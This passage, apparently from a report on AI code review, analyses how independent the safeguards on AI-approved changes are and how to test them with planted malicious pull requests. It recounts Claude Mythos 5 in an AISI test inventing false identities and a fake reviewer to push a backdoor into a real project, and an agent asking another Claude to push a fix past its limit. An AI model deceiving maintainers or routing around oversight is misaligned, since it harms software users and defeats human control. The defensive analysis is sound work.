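OpenAI's Auto-review stops an agent's session after repeated refusals, and code reviewers could use a similar limit. Rewind's reviewer, by contrast, can ask for changes and review them again without involving a human, which gives a persistent attacker more chances. A company could require human approval after the AI has refused a change, say, three times. The count should carry over to new pull requests containing similar code, or the attacker could reset it by closing one request and opening another.

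### Separation of duties between agents

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may write, approve and release the same change. Two employee accounts usually belong to two different people, but two agents with separate accounts may run on the same model, answer to the same engineer or take requests from each other. A company therefore has to decide what counts as a separate party.

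Rewind requires a human to merge any change that an agent wrote. According to North, this person becomes accountable for the change. Rewind built the rule into its tools and presents it to auditors as evidence that no AI both writes and releases code alone.

The rule depends on knowing who wrote the code. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent for a change and opens the pull request from their own account. GitHub lists the engineer as the author, so software that relies on GitHub's record would treat the change as human-written. One AI would then be approving another AI's code, and the engineer could merge it without reading it. North doesn't say how Rewind treats these cases. The payments company avoids the problem by requiring someone other than the author to merge every change. This also hinders anyone who has stolen one engineer's account.

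Anthropic had deliberately kept its incident-response agent from pushing fixes on its own, but the agent exposed a different gap when it asked another Claude to push one. The human review worked because it applied to the change itself, regardless of who had asked for it.

Clinton concluded that a company should base its limits on what an agent can access and do, not on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model is capable of. Anthropic still lets its agents talk to each other, but recommends that they use the same channels as people. Before letting an AI approve code, a company should check whether a coding agent can contact the reviewer outside the pull request, where it might argue for its change in a conversation that nobody else reads.

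### An agent that vouched for its own code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, the agent instead tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities, including a second reviewer, and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change.

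The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one of these identities posed as a user of the software and announced that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The attempt lasted 34 hours. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer closed the pull request.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, though AISI says this doesn't fully explain its behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, but AISI traces most of those actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. The case shows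 that an agent can try such a thing without anyone telling it to, but it doesn't establish how often a company's coding agent would.

GitHub wouldn't have counted the false endorsement towards a required approval, because the account had no write permission. But it could still have misled an AI reviewer that reads the comments. Invented approvals were among the most effective deceptions in the test by Melo and colleagues, and this one would at least have appeared in a real comment. The reviewer's software should therefore leave out comments from accounts without write permission, or use GitHub's records to tell the model who wrote each one.

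In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in a simulation where the agent couldn't harm anyone. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It continued the attack anyway in every run, even after 16 such edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

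Five of the six other models Järviniemi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

These results are a reason to give little weight to a coding agent's assurance that its own change is safe. They also suggest that a company can't learn how an agent will behave during a long, difficult task by questioning it beforehand. Instructing the agent to stay within the task stopped most of the simulated attacks, but it can't replace denying the agent permission to merge.

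### How carefully humans review

Human reviewers stopped both Mythos 5 and Anthropic's incident-response agent, but requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that result. AISI called the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

In Vercel's experiment, the AI classifier correctly flagged a change to the site's redirects as HIGH, but a person reviewed, approved and merged it. The change then caused an incident that forced Vercel to roll back the deployment.

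One argument for AI approval is that people will review dangerous changes more carefully if they have fewer harmless ones to read. Vercel's figures offer some support for this. Each reviewer's workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of HIGH changes that reviewers rubber-stamped fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%, so lack of time was evidently not the only reason for careless approvals.

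Vercel's figures suggest that inattentive reviewers would let more security changes through without careful review than the classifier would. Of 100 security changes, the classifier would label eight LOW, so no human would have to review them. Human reviewers would get the other 92 and rubber-stamp about 11 if they treated security changes like other HIGH changes. About 19 in 100 would then get no careful human review. This rough estimate leaves out any changes that the CODEOWNERS rule would catch, and a careful reviewer can still miss a hidden flaw.

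Vercel goes further and calls its old system of mandatory review "theater". Its evidence is that engineers reverted two of the 513 LOW changes that people had reviewed, and none of the 671 that skipped review. This difference could easily be chance, since both reversals would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time even if review had no effect. Engineers also chose which LOW changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones they were less sure about. Vercel can conclude that skipping review caused no visible increase in reversals, but neither group is known to have contained an attack.

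A company that counts a human merge as a safeguard should therefore check what the person does before merging. GitHub records when a pull request was ready and when someone approved or merged it, so the payments company could look for AI-approved changes that people merged within a minute or two. If most were merged that quickly, the company shouldn't count the merge as an independent review of the account-number library.

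## Checking that the safeguards would fail independently

Rewind accepted its most serious risks because several independent safeguards would have to fail at once. Two safeguards are independent if learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other fails. A person who merges a change after seeing the AI's approval may not be independent of the AI. Suppose people notice 50% of harmful changes when they judge the code on their own, but only 10% once an AI has approved it. If the AI misses 5% of harmful changes, a company that assumes independence would expect 2.5% to get past both (5% × 50%), but 4.5% would (5% × 90%).

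The payments company could restore some independence by hiding the AI's verdict until the person merging has recorded a view of the change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own judgement before seeing it.

### When failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose the payments company relies on an AI review, automated tests and the person who merges, and each misses 5% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given harmful change is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

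Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for systems whose parts can fail together. The beta factor, β, is the share of each part's failures that come from a common cause, an event that disables all the parts at once. If β is 10% and each of three safeguards misses 500 out of 10,000 harmful changes, 50 of those are the same changes for all three. Each safeguard's other 450 misses are independent, so all three miss the same change by coincidence about once (10,000 × 0.045³). In total, about 51 of the 10,000 changes get through, or roughly 1 in 200.

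For *n* safeguards that each miss a share *p* of attacks, the model gives a joint miss rate of about βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding a safeguard with the same weakness reduces only the second term. A fourth such safeguard would reduce the number of missed changes from about 51 to 50, whereas four independent safeguards would miss 1 in 160,000. Similarly, the three measures that *GitInject* combined still let through a misleading description, because none of them dealt with descriptions.

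If even one in 400 of each safeguard's misses came from a cause shared by all the safeguards, the joint rate would double from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 4,000. A company could hardly rule this out by testing, because it would have to try about 24,000 representative attacks without a single success to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 8,000 succeed. Butler and Finelli make a similar argument about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that when failures must be extremely rare, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently.

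### An attacker who chooses and retries

Even the figure of 1 in 200 depends on harmful changes arriving at random, as accidents do. An attacker can look for the kind of change that all three safeguards miss and submit only that kind. Ghanem adds that a trick that works against one model often works against related models, so the attacker may be able to reuse it at another company.

Retrying also helps the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, 100 attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. At 1 in 8,000, that falls to about 1%. Real attempts aren't independent, since many will fail for the same reason, but the attacker can also learn from each refusal.

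Some attackers can test a harmful change against the safeguards without opening a pull request. North writes that Rewind's engineers can run the full panel of AI reviewers on their own machines, with the same rules, in about two minutes. This saves honest engineers time, but a dishonest one could keep revising a harmful change until the panel found nothing. At the payments company, such an insider could also run the automated tests privately. Once a change reliably passed both, the only remaining safeguard would be the person merging, who in the example misses one harmful change in 20.

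Ordinary code that applies a fixed rule is harder to get past by repetition or persuasion. A rule that sends every change on a protected path to a human does so on every attempt, however persuasive the change's description is. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review is unreliable without some deterministic standard to check the code against. According to Ghanem, deterministic tools are limited in what they cover, rather than in their independence.

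For the account-number library, the company could keep several thousand account numbers and their correct formatting in a protected file. Ordinary code could then reject any change to the library that altered how one of those numbers is formatted. An attacker couldn't get past this check by persuasion, but could write a change that affects only account numbers missing from the file.

### The smallest sets of failures

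To multiply the failure probabilities, the company also needs to know which failures must happen together. Engineers list these combinations as minimal cut sets. The failures in each set are enough to cause the harm, but would not be if any one of them were removed.

For the payments company, a harmful change counts as getting through if it reaches the first 1% of customers, so the staged release limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In every row of the table except the last, we assume that the attacker can already open a pull request, perhaps from a stolen developer account. We also assume that GitHub enforces human approval on the refund code, and that a human can approve a change there even if the AI objects.

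| Code changed | Failures that must coincide | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Account-number library | The AI approves the change, the tests miss it and the person merging misses it | 3 |
| Account-number library | A thief has the app's private key, the tests miss the change and the person merging misses it | 3 |
| Account-number library | A thief has a key that can also report test results, and the person merging misses the change | 2 |
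| Refund code | One colleague wrongly approves and merges the change, and the tests miss it | 2 |
| Refund code | A colleague lets through a harmful policy change, the AI then approves the refund change, the tests miss it and the person merging misses it | 4 |
| Either | An attacker controls an administrator's account | 1 |

The company protects the refund code more strictly than the library, but one careless colleague and a gap in the tests are still enough to let a harmful refund change through. It counted human approval and human merging as two safeguards, but the same person can do both. The company could require someone else to merge, or let a serious objection from the AI block the change until another person has looked at it.

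The number of failures in a set doesn't show how likely they are to happen together. A colleague who knows that the refund code depends on their approval may read it closely, whereas the person merging a library change may trust the AI. But a set with only one failure deserves attention however unlikely it is, because no other safeguard would protect customers if that failure happened.

### Searching for common causes

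One event can also cause several of the failures in a set. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair of safeguards, not of either one alone. The payments company's six safeguards form 15 pairs, so the company can check what the safeguards in each pair both depend on.

An administrator's account is the most obvious shared dependency, since anyone who controls it can turn off the required approvals and tests together. The company could have its deployment system refuse any version that contains a change without a recorded approval, and give that system different administrators. An attacker would then need to take over two accounts. This doesn't help if one person administers both systems, or if one stolen login works for both.

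The runner, the machine that executes the automated jobs, is easier to overlook. Tests run the code in the pull request, which may be an attacker's. If the AI review then runs on the same machine, that code could alter the reviewer's software or result, and one change would defeat both safeguards. Separate, freshly created machines prevent this, provided they don't share a cache as Cline's jobs did.

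Safeguards that rely on the same policy file can be hard to separate. As the earlier payments table showed, altering that file defeats both the base-commit rule and human approval. If the company also lists its protected paths in CODEOWNERS, an attacker must change two files. But a busy colleague could approve both edits in a single pull request, so the files should have different owners.

A single vendor can also cause several safeguards to fail together. If the same company supplies the model, runs the review service and holds the app's private key, an intruder at that company may control all the AI safeguards that the customer considers separate. Hosting the service internally doesn't remove the problem. According to Extra CODEOWNERS, someone who compromises its service or database can falsify its checks in every repository where it is installed.

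A shared vendor can also fail without being attacked. If a model provider goes offline, a dozen AI reviewers that use it may stop at once. The software that combines their findings must distinguish a reviewer that found nothing from one that never ran. Extra CODEOWNERS has a rule that incomplete or contradictory evidence never produces a success, so an outage delays merges without causing them to be approved.

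A company can find most of these dependencies by reading its settings and asking who administers what. It needs experiments to find out whether two models share blind spots, because no setting shows this.

### Evidence from separately written programs

Engineers faced the same question before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the results decides the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random cases.

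The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Although the students had worked separately, they made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of those cases.

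*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding-agent systems, using models from several companies, produced 48 programs that passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs calculated the wrong circle around three points, an error that appeared across different agents and programming languages.

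A vote among three of these programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two sound programs could outvote it. Apart from such outliers, voting helped much less. Ninety-five percent of single programs had no more than 429 failures, and 95% of groups of three had no more than 419.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks, testing twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program must accept, which is a bad sign for security because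 attackers look for such inputs.

### Whether AI reviewers miss the same flaws

These experiments measured how models write code, but in code review, one well-founded objection can stop a change. A company therefore needs to know how often all its reviewers miss the same flaw.

The most direct evidence comes from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight recent models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. All eight models missed 23 of them, when fewer than one would be expected if their misses had been independent.

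Some of this overlap may come from the difficulty of the vulnerabilities, since they had all made it into real projects. Whatever the cause, an attacker can take advantage of a change that no reviewer understands. The study covered accidental flaws, so it doesn't show how much models overlap when someone is trying to deceive them.

The same results also show the value of using different models. Together the eight models found 91% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 78.1% for the best single model. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each of five models caught some vulnerabilities that the others missed. In a smaller test of code review, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) found that all five models reported something in 55 of 150 samples, while none reported anything in 19.

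Studies outside code review suggest that using models from different companies is weak evidence that they will fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Ghanem points out that vendors train on overlapping collections of public code, so their models can learn the same bad practices or the same deliberately poisoned examples.

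Adding judges from other companies also brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how sentences relate to each other. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the last four models together added only about a fifth of a vote. People disagree on many of the questions, so the exact figure may not apply to code, but the pattern matches the fourth safeguard in the beta-factor example.

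Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects such results to the chance of a joint miss. If two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the reviewers fail independently, and the second is the increase from their making the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 5%, a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 138. The beta-factor model with a β of 10% gives nearly the same rate, 1 in 142. When misses are rare, a company can therefore use a measured correlation as a rough estimate of β.

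Gorbett and colleagues tested how pairs of models judged whether statements were true, mostly by reading signals inside the models. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the two. A company choosing a second reviewer should therefore check how many attacks the reviewer catches, not only who made it.

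### Anthropic's narrowly scoped reviewers

Anthropic relies more on giving its review agents different tasks than on using different models. Clinton writes that the agents, each with a narrow focus, "do not share biases and blindspots" and that other reviewers can catch a mistake one agent makes. Clinton offers no measurements to support either claim.

The two benefits also conflict, because the narrower each agent's task, the fewer agents look for the same flaw. If only one of a dozen agents considers how the payments library pads an account number, a harmful change to the padding has one relevant reviewer.

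Experiments mostly suggest that giving a model a new role changes its mistakes only a little. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) gave copies of one model different personas, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.690 to 0.648. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing how they prompted a model had a negligible effect on which tests its programs failed, while changing the model had a much larger effect.

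The choice of role can matter, though. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.858 between a model acting as an advocate and the same model acting as a domain expert, but only 0.516 between the advocate and a skeptic. *DIANOIA* (2026) measured writing code rather than reviewing it. Its three roles had slightly negative correlations on short programming problems, averaging about −0.15, so one role tended to succeed where another failed.

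The table applies Gorbett and colleagues' formula to some of these correlations, assuming two reviewers that each miss 5% of attacks. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1 in 400 |
| Different model families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 1 in 67 |
| Same model family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 1 in 51 |
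| Same model, different personas (*Social Chain of Thought*) | 0.648 | 1 in 30 |
| Same model, same persona (*Social Chain of Thought*) | 0.690 | 1 in 28 |

Clinton's statement is therefore too strong. Narrow tasks may help agents notice flaws that a general reviewer would overlook, and separate conversations keep one agent's mistaken conclusion from influencing the others, but neither prevents the same model from making the same mistake several times. Making agents prove their findings, as Anthropic does, doesn't prevent this either, because it filters out false alarms and can't reveal a flaw that no agent reported.

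Besides these agents, Anthropic uses conventional security scanners, which work by fixed rules, and has people review a sample of automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. For the kinds of flaw they cover, the scanners are a more independent check than another copy of Claude would be.

A direct test would be to plant the same flaws in realistic pull requests, then compare reviewers that share a model against reviewers that use different models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb proposed such a benchmark as future work in August 2026.

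### Rewind's advisory second vendor

Rewind packages its panel of specialists as a plugin for Claude Code, so the panel probably runs on Anthropic's models. Copilot could have provided a check from another vendor, but Rewind stopped requiring Copilot's agreement because the requirement held up good changes that Copilot couldn't review. North adds that the requirement had "no safety benefit" and that Rewind didn't want a veto it couldn't explain.

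Other evidence suggests these drawbacks are real. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked Copilot to review 30 pull requests, and it repeatedly failed on one of them. They also had two coding models respond to Copilot's comments on five pull requests that contained no defects. Each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs.

But a safety benefit that doesn't show up in a short trial with ordinary changes could still appear during an attack. Suppose Rewind's panel and Copilot each miss 5% of malicious changes, with the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families. Requiring both to approve would reduce the share that gets through from one in 20 to about one in 67. If their misses were independent, the share would be one in 400, but even with the correlation, Copilot would stop about 70% of the malicious changes that the panel misses.

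An advisory review provides this benefit only if someone acts on it. Rewind shows Copilot's findings to the engineer and uses them to calibrate its own system. An honest engineer may notice a warning and fix the problem, but an attacker who has taken over the engineer's account can ignore it and merge the change once Rewind's panel has approved it.

Rewind could keep most of the benefit if a serious security finding from Copilot still sent the change to a human. The veto would then have an explanation, because an engineer could read both the rule and the finding that triggered it.

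A message that Copilot couldn't review a change is harder to handle. If Rewind ignores it, an attacker may be able to avoid the second review by making a change that Copilot can't process. If Rewind sends all such changes to a human, the added work depends on how often they occur. The rate in *Fixed or Deleted?* was one in 30. At that rate, one or two of Rewind's forty or so daily pull requests would be sent to a human, and some of those would need a human reviewer anyway. Rewind hasn't published its own rate, which may have been much higher.

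A company that adds a second vendor should also ask which model that vendor uses. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note that public records rarely show this, so two products with different names may run on the same model. The payments company could limit the cost by requesting the second review only when its first AI reviewer is about to approve a change without a human reviewer. That would cover the account-number library, where only the tests and the person merging the change could catch the AI's mistake.

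## Testing the safeguards before and after granting authority

A company has to test its AI reviewer to find out whether it misses 5% of harmful changes or 30%, because the settings don't show this. It has to do so before the approvals count, and keep testing afterwards. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on adopting AI agents, written with agencies from four allied countries. The guidance advises companies to adopt agents in stages, starting with low-risk tasks, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. An AI approver is usually tried on past changes first, then run silently without deciding anything, then allowed to show its verdicts, and then given limited authority, which is later expanded.

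### From past changes to limited authority

Testing an agent on past changes is cheap and puts nothing at risk. North writes that before Rewind built its reviewer, the company ran a simulated panel on about 3,000 old pull requests. The simulation predicted how many the AI would approve, where it would disagree with the people who had shipped the changes, and what each review would cost (about $0.73). Intercom also tested its agent on old changes, and the agent objected to a one-line text edit. Engineers assumed the agent was wrong, then found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

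Old changes are a poor test of security, though, because almost all of them were harmless. The few that later caused an incident are the most useful, because the company knows that the reviewer should have refused them.

In a silent phase, the AI reviews new pull requests but its verdicts have no effect. The company should also hide the verdicts from human reviewers, so that it can compare them with independent decisions. Neither Rewind nor Vercel did this fully. Rewind's AI reviewer posted its verdicts throughout the one-week trial, so people may have agreed with it partly because they had seen its verdict. Vercel displayed the AI's label in a check on each pull request during its first phase, which it calls silent. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt before the labels were accurate enough.

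*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes a different use of this period. Ona spent two weeks looking for pull requests where the human reviewer had added nothing but approval. It then wrote a policy to cover similar changes. The policy excludes pull requests that change 1,000 or more lines, include database migrations or alter authentication.

In Vercel's second phase, its agent posted a comment on every pull request giving the label and the reasons for it. Engineers could click a link to dispute a label, and Vercel added the classifier's confirmed mistakes to its tests. Anthropic's new review agents also start by posting comments for a person to approve, according to Clinton.

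After a one-week trial, Rewind let approvals count in every repository of some of its GitHub organisations and in selected repositories of others. Vercel started with a single repository and is now taking others through the same three phases. Meta grants authority separately to each set of instructions for its code-writing agent. According to Adams and colleagues, each set needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reverts or human rejections, and Meta limits how many of its changes can merge unreviewed each day. Meta later relaxed its main risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. ARCTIC also moved in stages in spring 2026, according to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), from offline benchmarks to predictions that engineers could rate, and then to merging without prior peer review.

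### Deciding when to proceed and when to stop

Rewind would let the AI's approvals count only if people agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time. That threshold is well below the roughly 99% agreement that North reports.

A 90% threshold is easier to pass than it sounds. At Vercel, people requested changes on only 0.9% of LOW pull requests, so a program that approved every one without reading it would also have passed. The changes that people rejected would be a more informative test for Rewind. If people reject 20 of 1,000 changes and the AI approves all 1,000, it agrees with them 98% of the time but misses every problem they found.

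PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) points out that approval rates can also mislead because some reviewers barely look at the changes. PagerDuty, which makes incident-response software, sorts changes into fifty groups based on ten kinds of work and five levels of impact. It plans to consider a group for automatic approval only once that group has enough examples and a high enough approval rate. That way, good results on documentation can't justify approving database changes. But this also leaves less evidence for each group, since 3,000 pull requests divided evenly would give each only 60. As of July, PagerDuty's system was still collecting evidence and made no merge decisions.

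Vercel decided in advance to end its experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or engineers' sentiment was negative. Rewind also set objective criteria so that, as North puts it, "nobody, including me, gets to advance this on enthusiasm".

Vercel's limit on reverts was loose for changes already selected as low-risk. Engineers reverted 0.39% of the LOW changes that people had reviewed. At that rate, Vercel would expect two or three reverts among the 671 LOW changes that skipped review, but the limit would have allowed 34. Vercel also compared its final result with a 1% threshold, which would have made a better stopping rule.

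None of these rules deals with attacks. A company could add one that suspends AI approvals if a planted malicious change gets past every safeguard.

### What revert and incident rates measure

Several companies have published encouraging results, which are listed in the table. For example, Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, a marketing software company, had no production incidents from more than 500 AI-approved changes in three months.

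| Company | Result | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 0 reverts in 671 LOW changes without human review | 2 reverts in 513 LOW changes with human review | Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed |
| Intercom | 0.53% of AI-written backend changes reverted | 5.39% of human-written backend changes | Compares authors, not reviewers |
| Rewind | No reverts or incidents | Nothing | Approvals had counted for only a week |
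| Customer.io | No incidents in over 500 approvals | Nothing | Small sample |
| Meta | One third of the revert rate and one fiftieth of the incident rate | Changes that RADAR did not review | RADAR handles changes selected for low risk |

Intercom's figures don't measure how well AI review works. If engineers give AI the simpler tasks and keep the riskier ones, AI-written code will have fewer reverts whoever reviews it. Intercom did pilot the AI reviewer, on just over 100 pull requests. Engineers reverted none of them, which is compatible with a true revert rate of up to about 3%.

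Selection could explain much of Meta's result. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. They give an example in which their risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause only 40% of incidents, so a flagged change would be about 13 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change, even before anyone reviewed either.

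*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed an unnamed software company for 28 months. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review spread, while the share that were reverts declined slightly. The researchers consider the lower revert rate evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents, and that growing volume can dilute the rate.

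Total incidents can also grow even when the rate of incidents per change stays steady. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes.

A company could make a fairer comparison by sending a random half of its AI-approved changes to a human as well. But if the usual revert rate is 0.39%, each half would need about 6,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled.

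Even that experiment would measure only accidents, since engineers won't revert a backdoor they haven't noticed. Attacks are also rare. If nobody attacks during a three-month trial, a reviewer that would approve every malicious change can have the same perfect record as one that would stop them all.

### Planting malicious changes

The company therefore has to stage the attacks itself. Clinton writes that Anthropic's security team tests its new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes, but gives no results.

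*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes more fully how Datadog tested BewAIre, its tool for detecting malicious pull requests. For testing, Datadog collected real attacks, simulated attacks written by people and by models, and harmless changes, including some that looked dangerous. It adds new examples every week. The tool also ran in shadow mode for several months while security staff checked its alerts. Datadog's own attack specialists tried to deceive it as well.

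BewAIre classified over 99.3% of the test changes correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool catches attacks when most changes are harmless. If 50 of 1,000 changes were malicious, a tool could miss seven of them and still be 99.3% accurate. Balanced accuracy is a better guide because it averages the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed. Datadog reports a balanced accuracy of over 93.5%, so BewAIre could have missed nearly 13% of the malicious changes if it passed every harmless one. Datadog says the tool has since detected penetration tests and real attacks in live use, including activity from the hackerbot-claw campaign.

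A planted change is a useful test only if it would do harm. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 attacks on ten open-source projects, then ran each one to confirm that it worked and that the project's relevant tests still passed. They counted an attack as detected only if the review identified the planted harm, so an unrelated complaint about the same code didn't count.

The payments company could do the same with its account-number library. It could change how the library pads short numbers, confirm that a test refund goes to the wrong account, and then submit the change for review. It should do this in a separate copy of the repository, with the same rules, reviewer and tests but no connection to production. A copy is better than a simulator, which can miss attacks that work on GitHub.

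The test should include the person who merges the code, without telling them which changes are planted. The company can then record which safeguards missed each planted change, and measure rather than guess how often the AI and the person miss the same ones.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the reviewer catches all 60 planted changes. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would still have a 4.6% chance of doing so (0.95⁶⁰), so the company can't confidently rule out a miss rate near 5%. If the reviewer catches 300 out of 300, the highest miss rate the company can't confidently rule out falls to about 1%. With no misses, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. A single miss in 60 tests raises the limit from about 5% to nearly 8%.

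These limits hold only if the planted changes are a fair sample of what attackers would try. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one test than to 300. If the 60 changes cover three kinds of attack, with 20 examples each, the miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 14% even with a perfect score.

The choice of attacks can change the result a great deal. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, detection ranged from 29% to 79%, depending on the reviewer, the model and how the pull requests presented the same attacks. The strongest model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may do better. But a company that tests only one presentation may greatly overestimate how well its reviewer would detect attacks presented another way.

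### Re-reading approvals after the rollout

Once the AI's approvals count, people stop reviewing many changes, so they begin to lose the evidence that justified relying on those approvals. PagerDuty plans to replace some of that evidence by having people re-read a sample of merged changes. It also suggests periodically returning a whole group of changes to full human review, partly because the engineers who adopt AI approval first may be the most forgiving of its mistakes.

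Suppose people re-read a random 10% of approvals and spot half of the bad ones they read. They then have a 5% chance of catching any given bad approval, and about a 40% chance of catching at least one in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It takes 59 bad approvals for the chance of catching at least one to reach 95%. Random sampling can therefore reveal a reviewer that has become careless, but it will probably miss a single attack.

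Anthropic gets more from its sample by weighting it towards riskier changes. Suppose the payments company's AI approves 80 changes a week, including eight to the account-number library. A random 10% sample means re-reading eight changes. If people re-read the eight library changes instead, their chance of noticing a bad library change rises from 5% to 50%. An attacker could then rely on the other 72 going unread, so the company should also re-read a few of those at random.

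The company can also add planted changes to the sample to check whether its readers spot half of the bad approvals. Rewind's quarterly review includes a sample of the AI's comments, which may reveal that its judgement has drifted. But reading comments won't reveal a flaw that the AI never mentioned, so people also need to read the code it approved.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the model, prompt, rules and permissions that the company tested. The table lists suggested tests to repeat when one of them changes.

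| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | All planted changes, then a silent phase |
| Prompt or instruction file | All planted changes, plus past changes that the AI judged wrongly |
| Approval rule or protected path | The trial on past changes, to see which would no longer need a human |
| Permission or credential | Attempts to push, approve and merge in a trial repository |
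| Vendor's product | The tests for each part that the update affects |

The company can retest before a new model takes over only if it controls when the switch happens, so it should fix the model version where the vendor allows this. The retest should also cover more than the quality of reviews. After a model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent to push a fix, and testing reviews with planted pull requests wouldn't have revealed that behavior.

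Vercel runs three prompt-injection tests every time it deploys its classifier, and the classifier must pass all three. Three tests are far too few to establish that it rarely misses an attack, but they can quickly show that an update has reopened a known weakness.

Lamb and colleagues test whether newly released models can fool BewAIre and whether they would improve it. A company should do the same even when its own system hasn't changed, because attackers get new models too.

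### What auditors ask for

Many business customers expect a software supplier to have a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the supplier's controls, or certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both cover how a company controls changes to its software.

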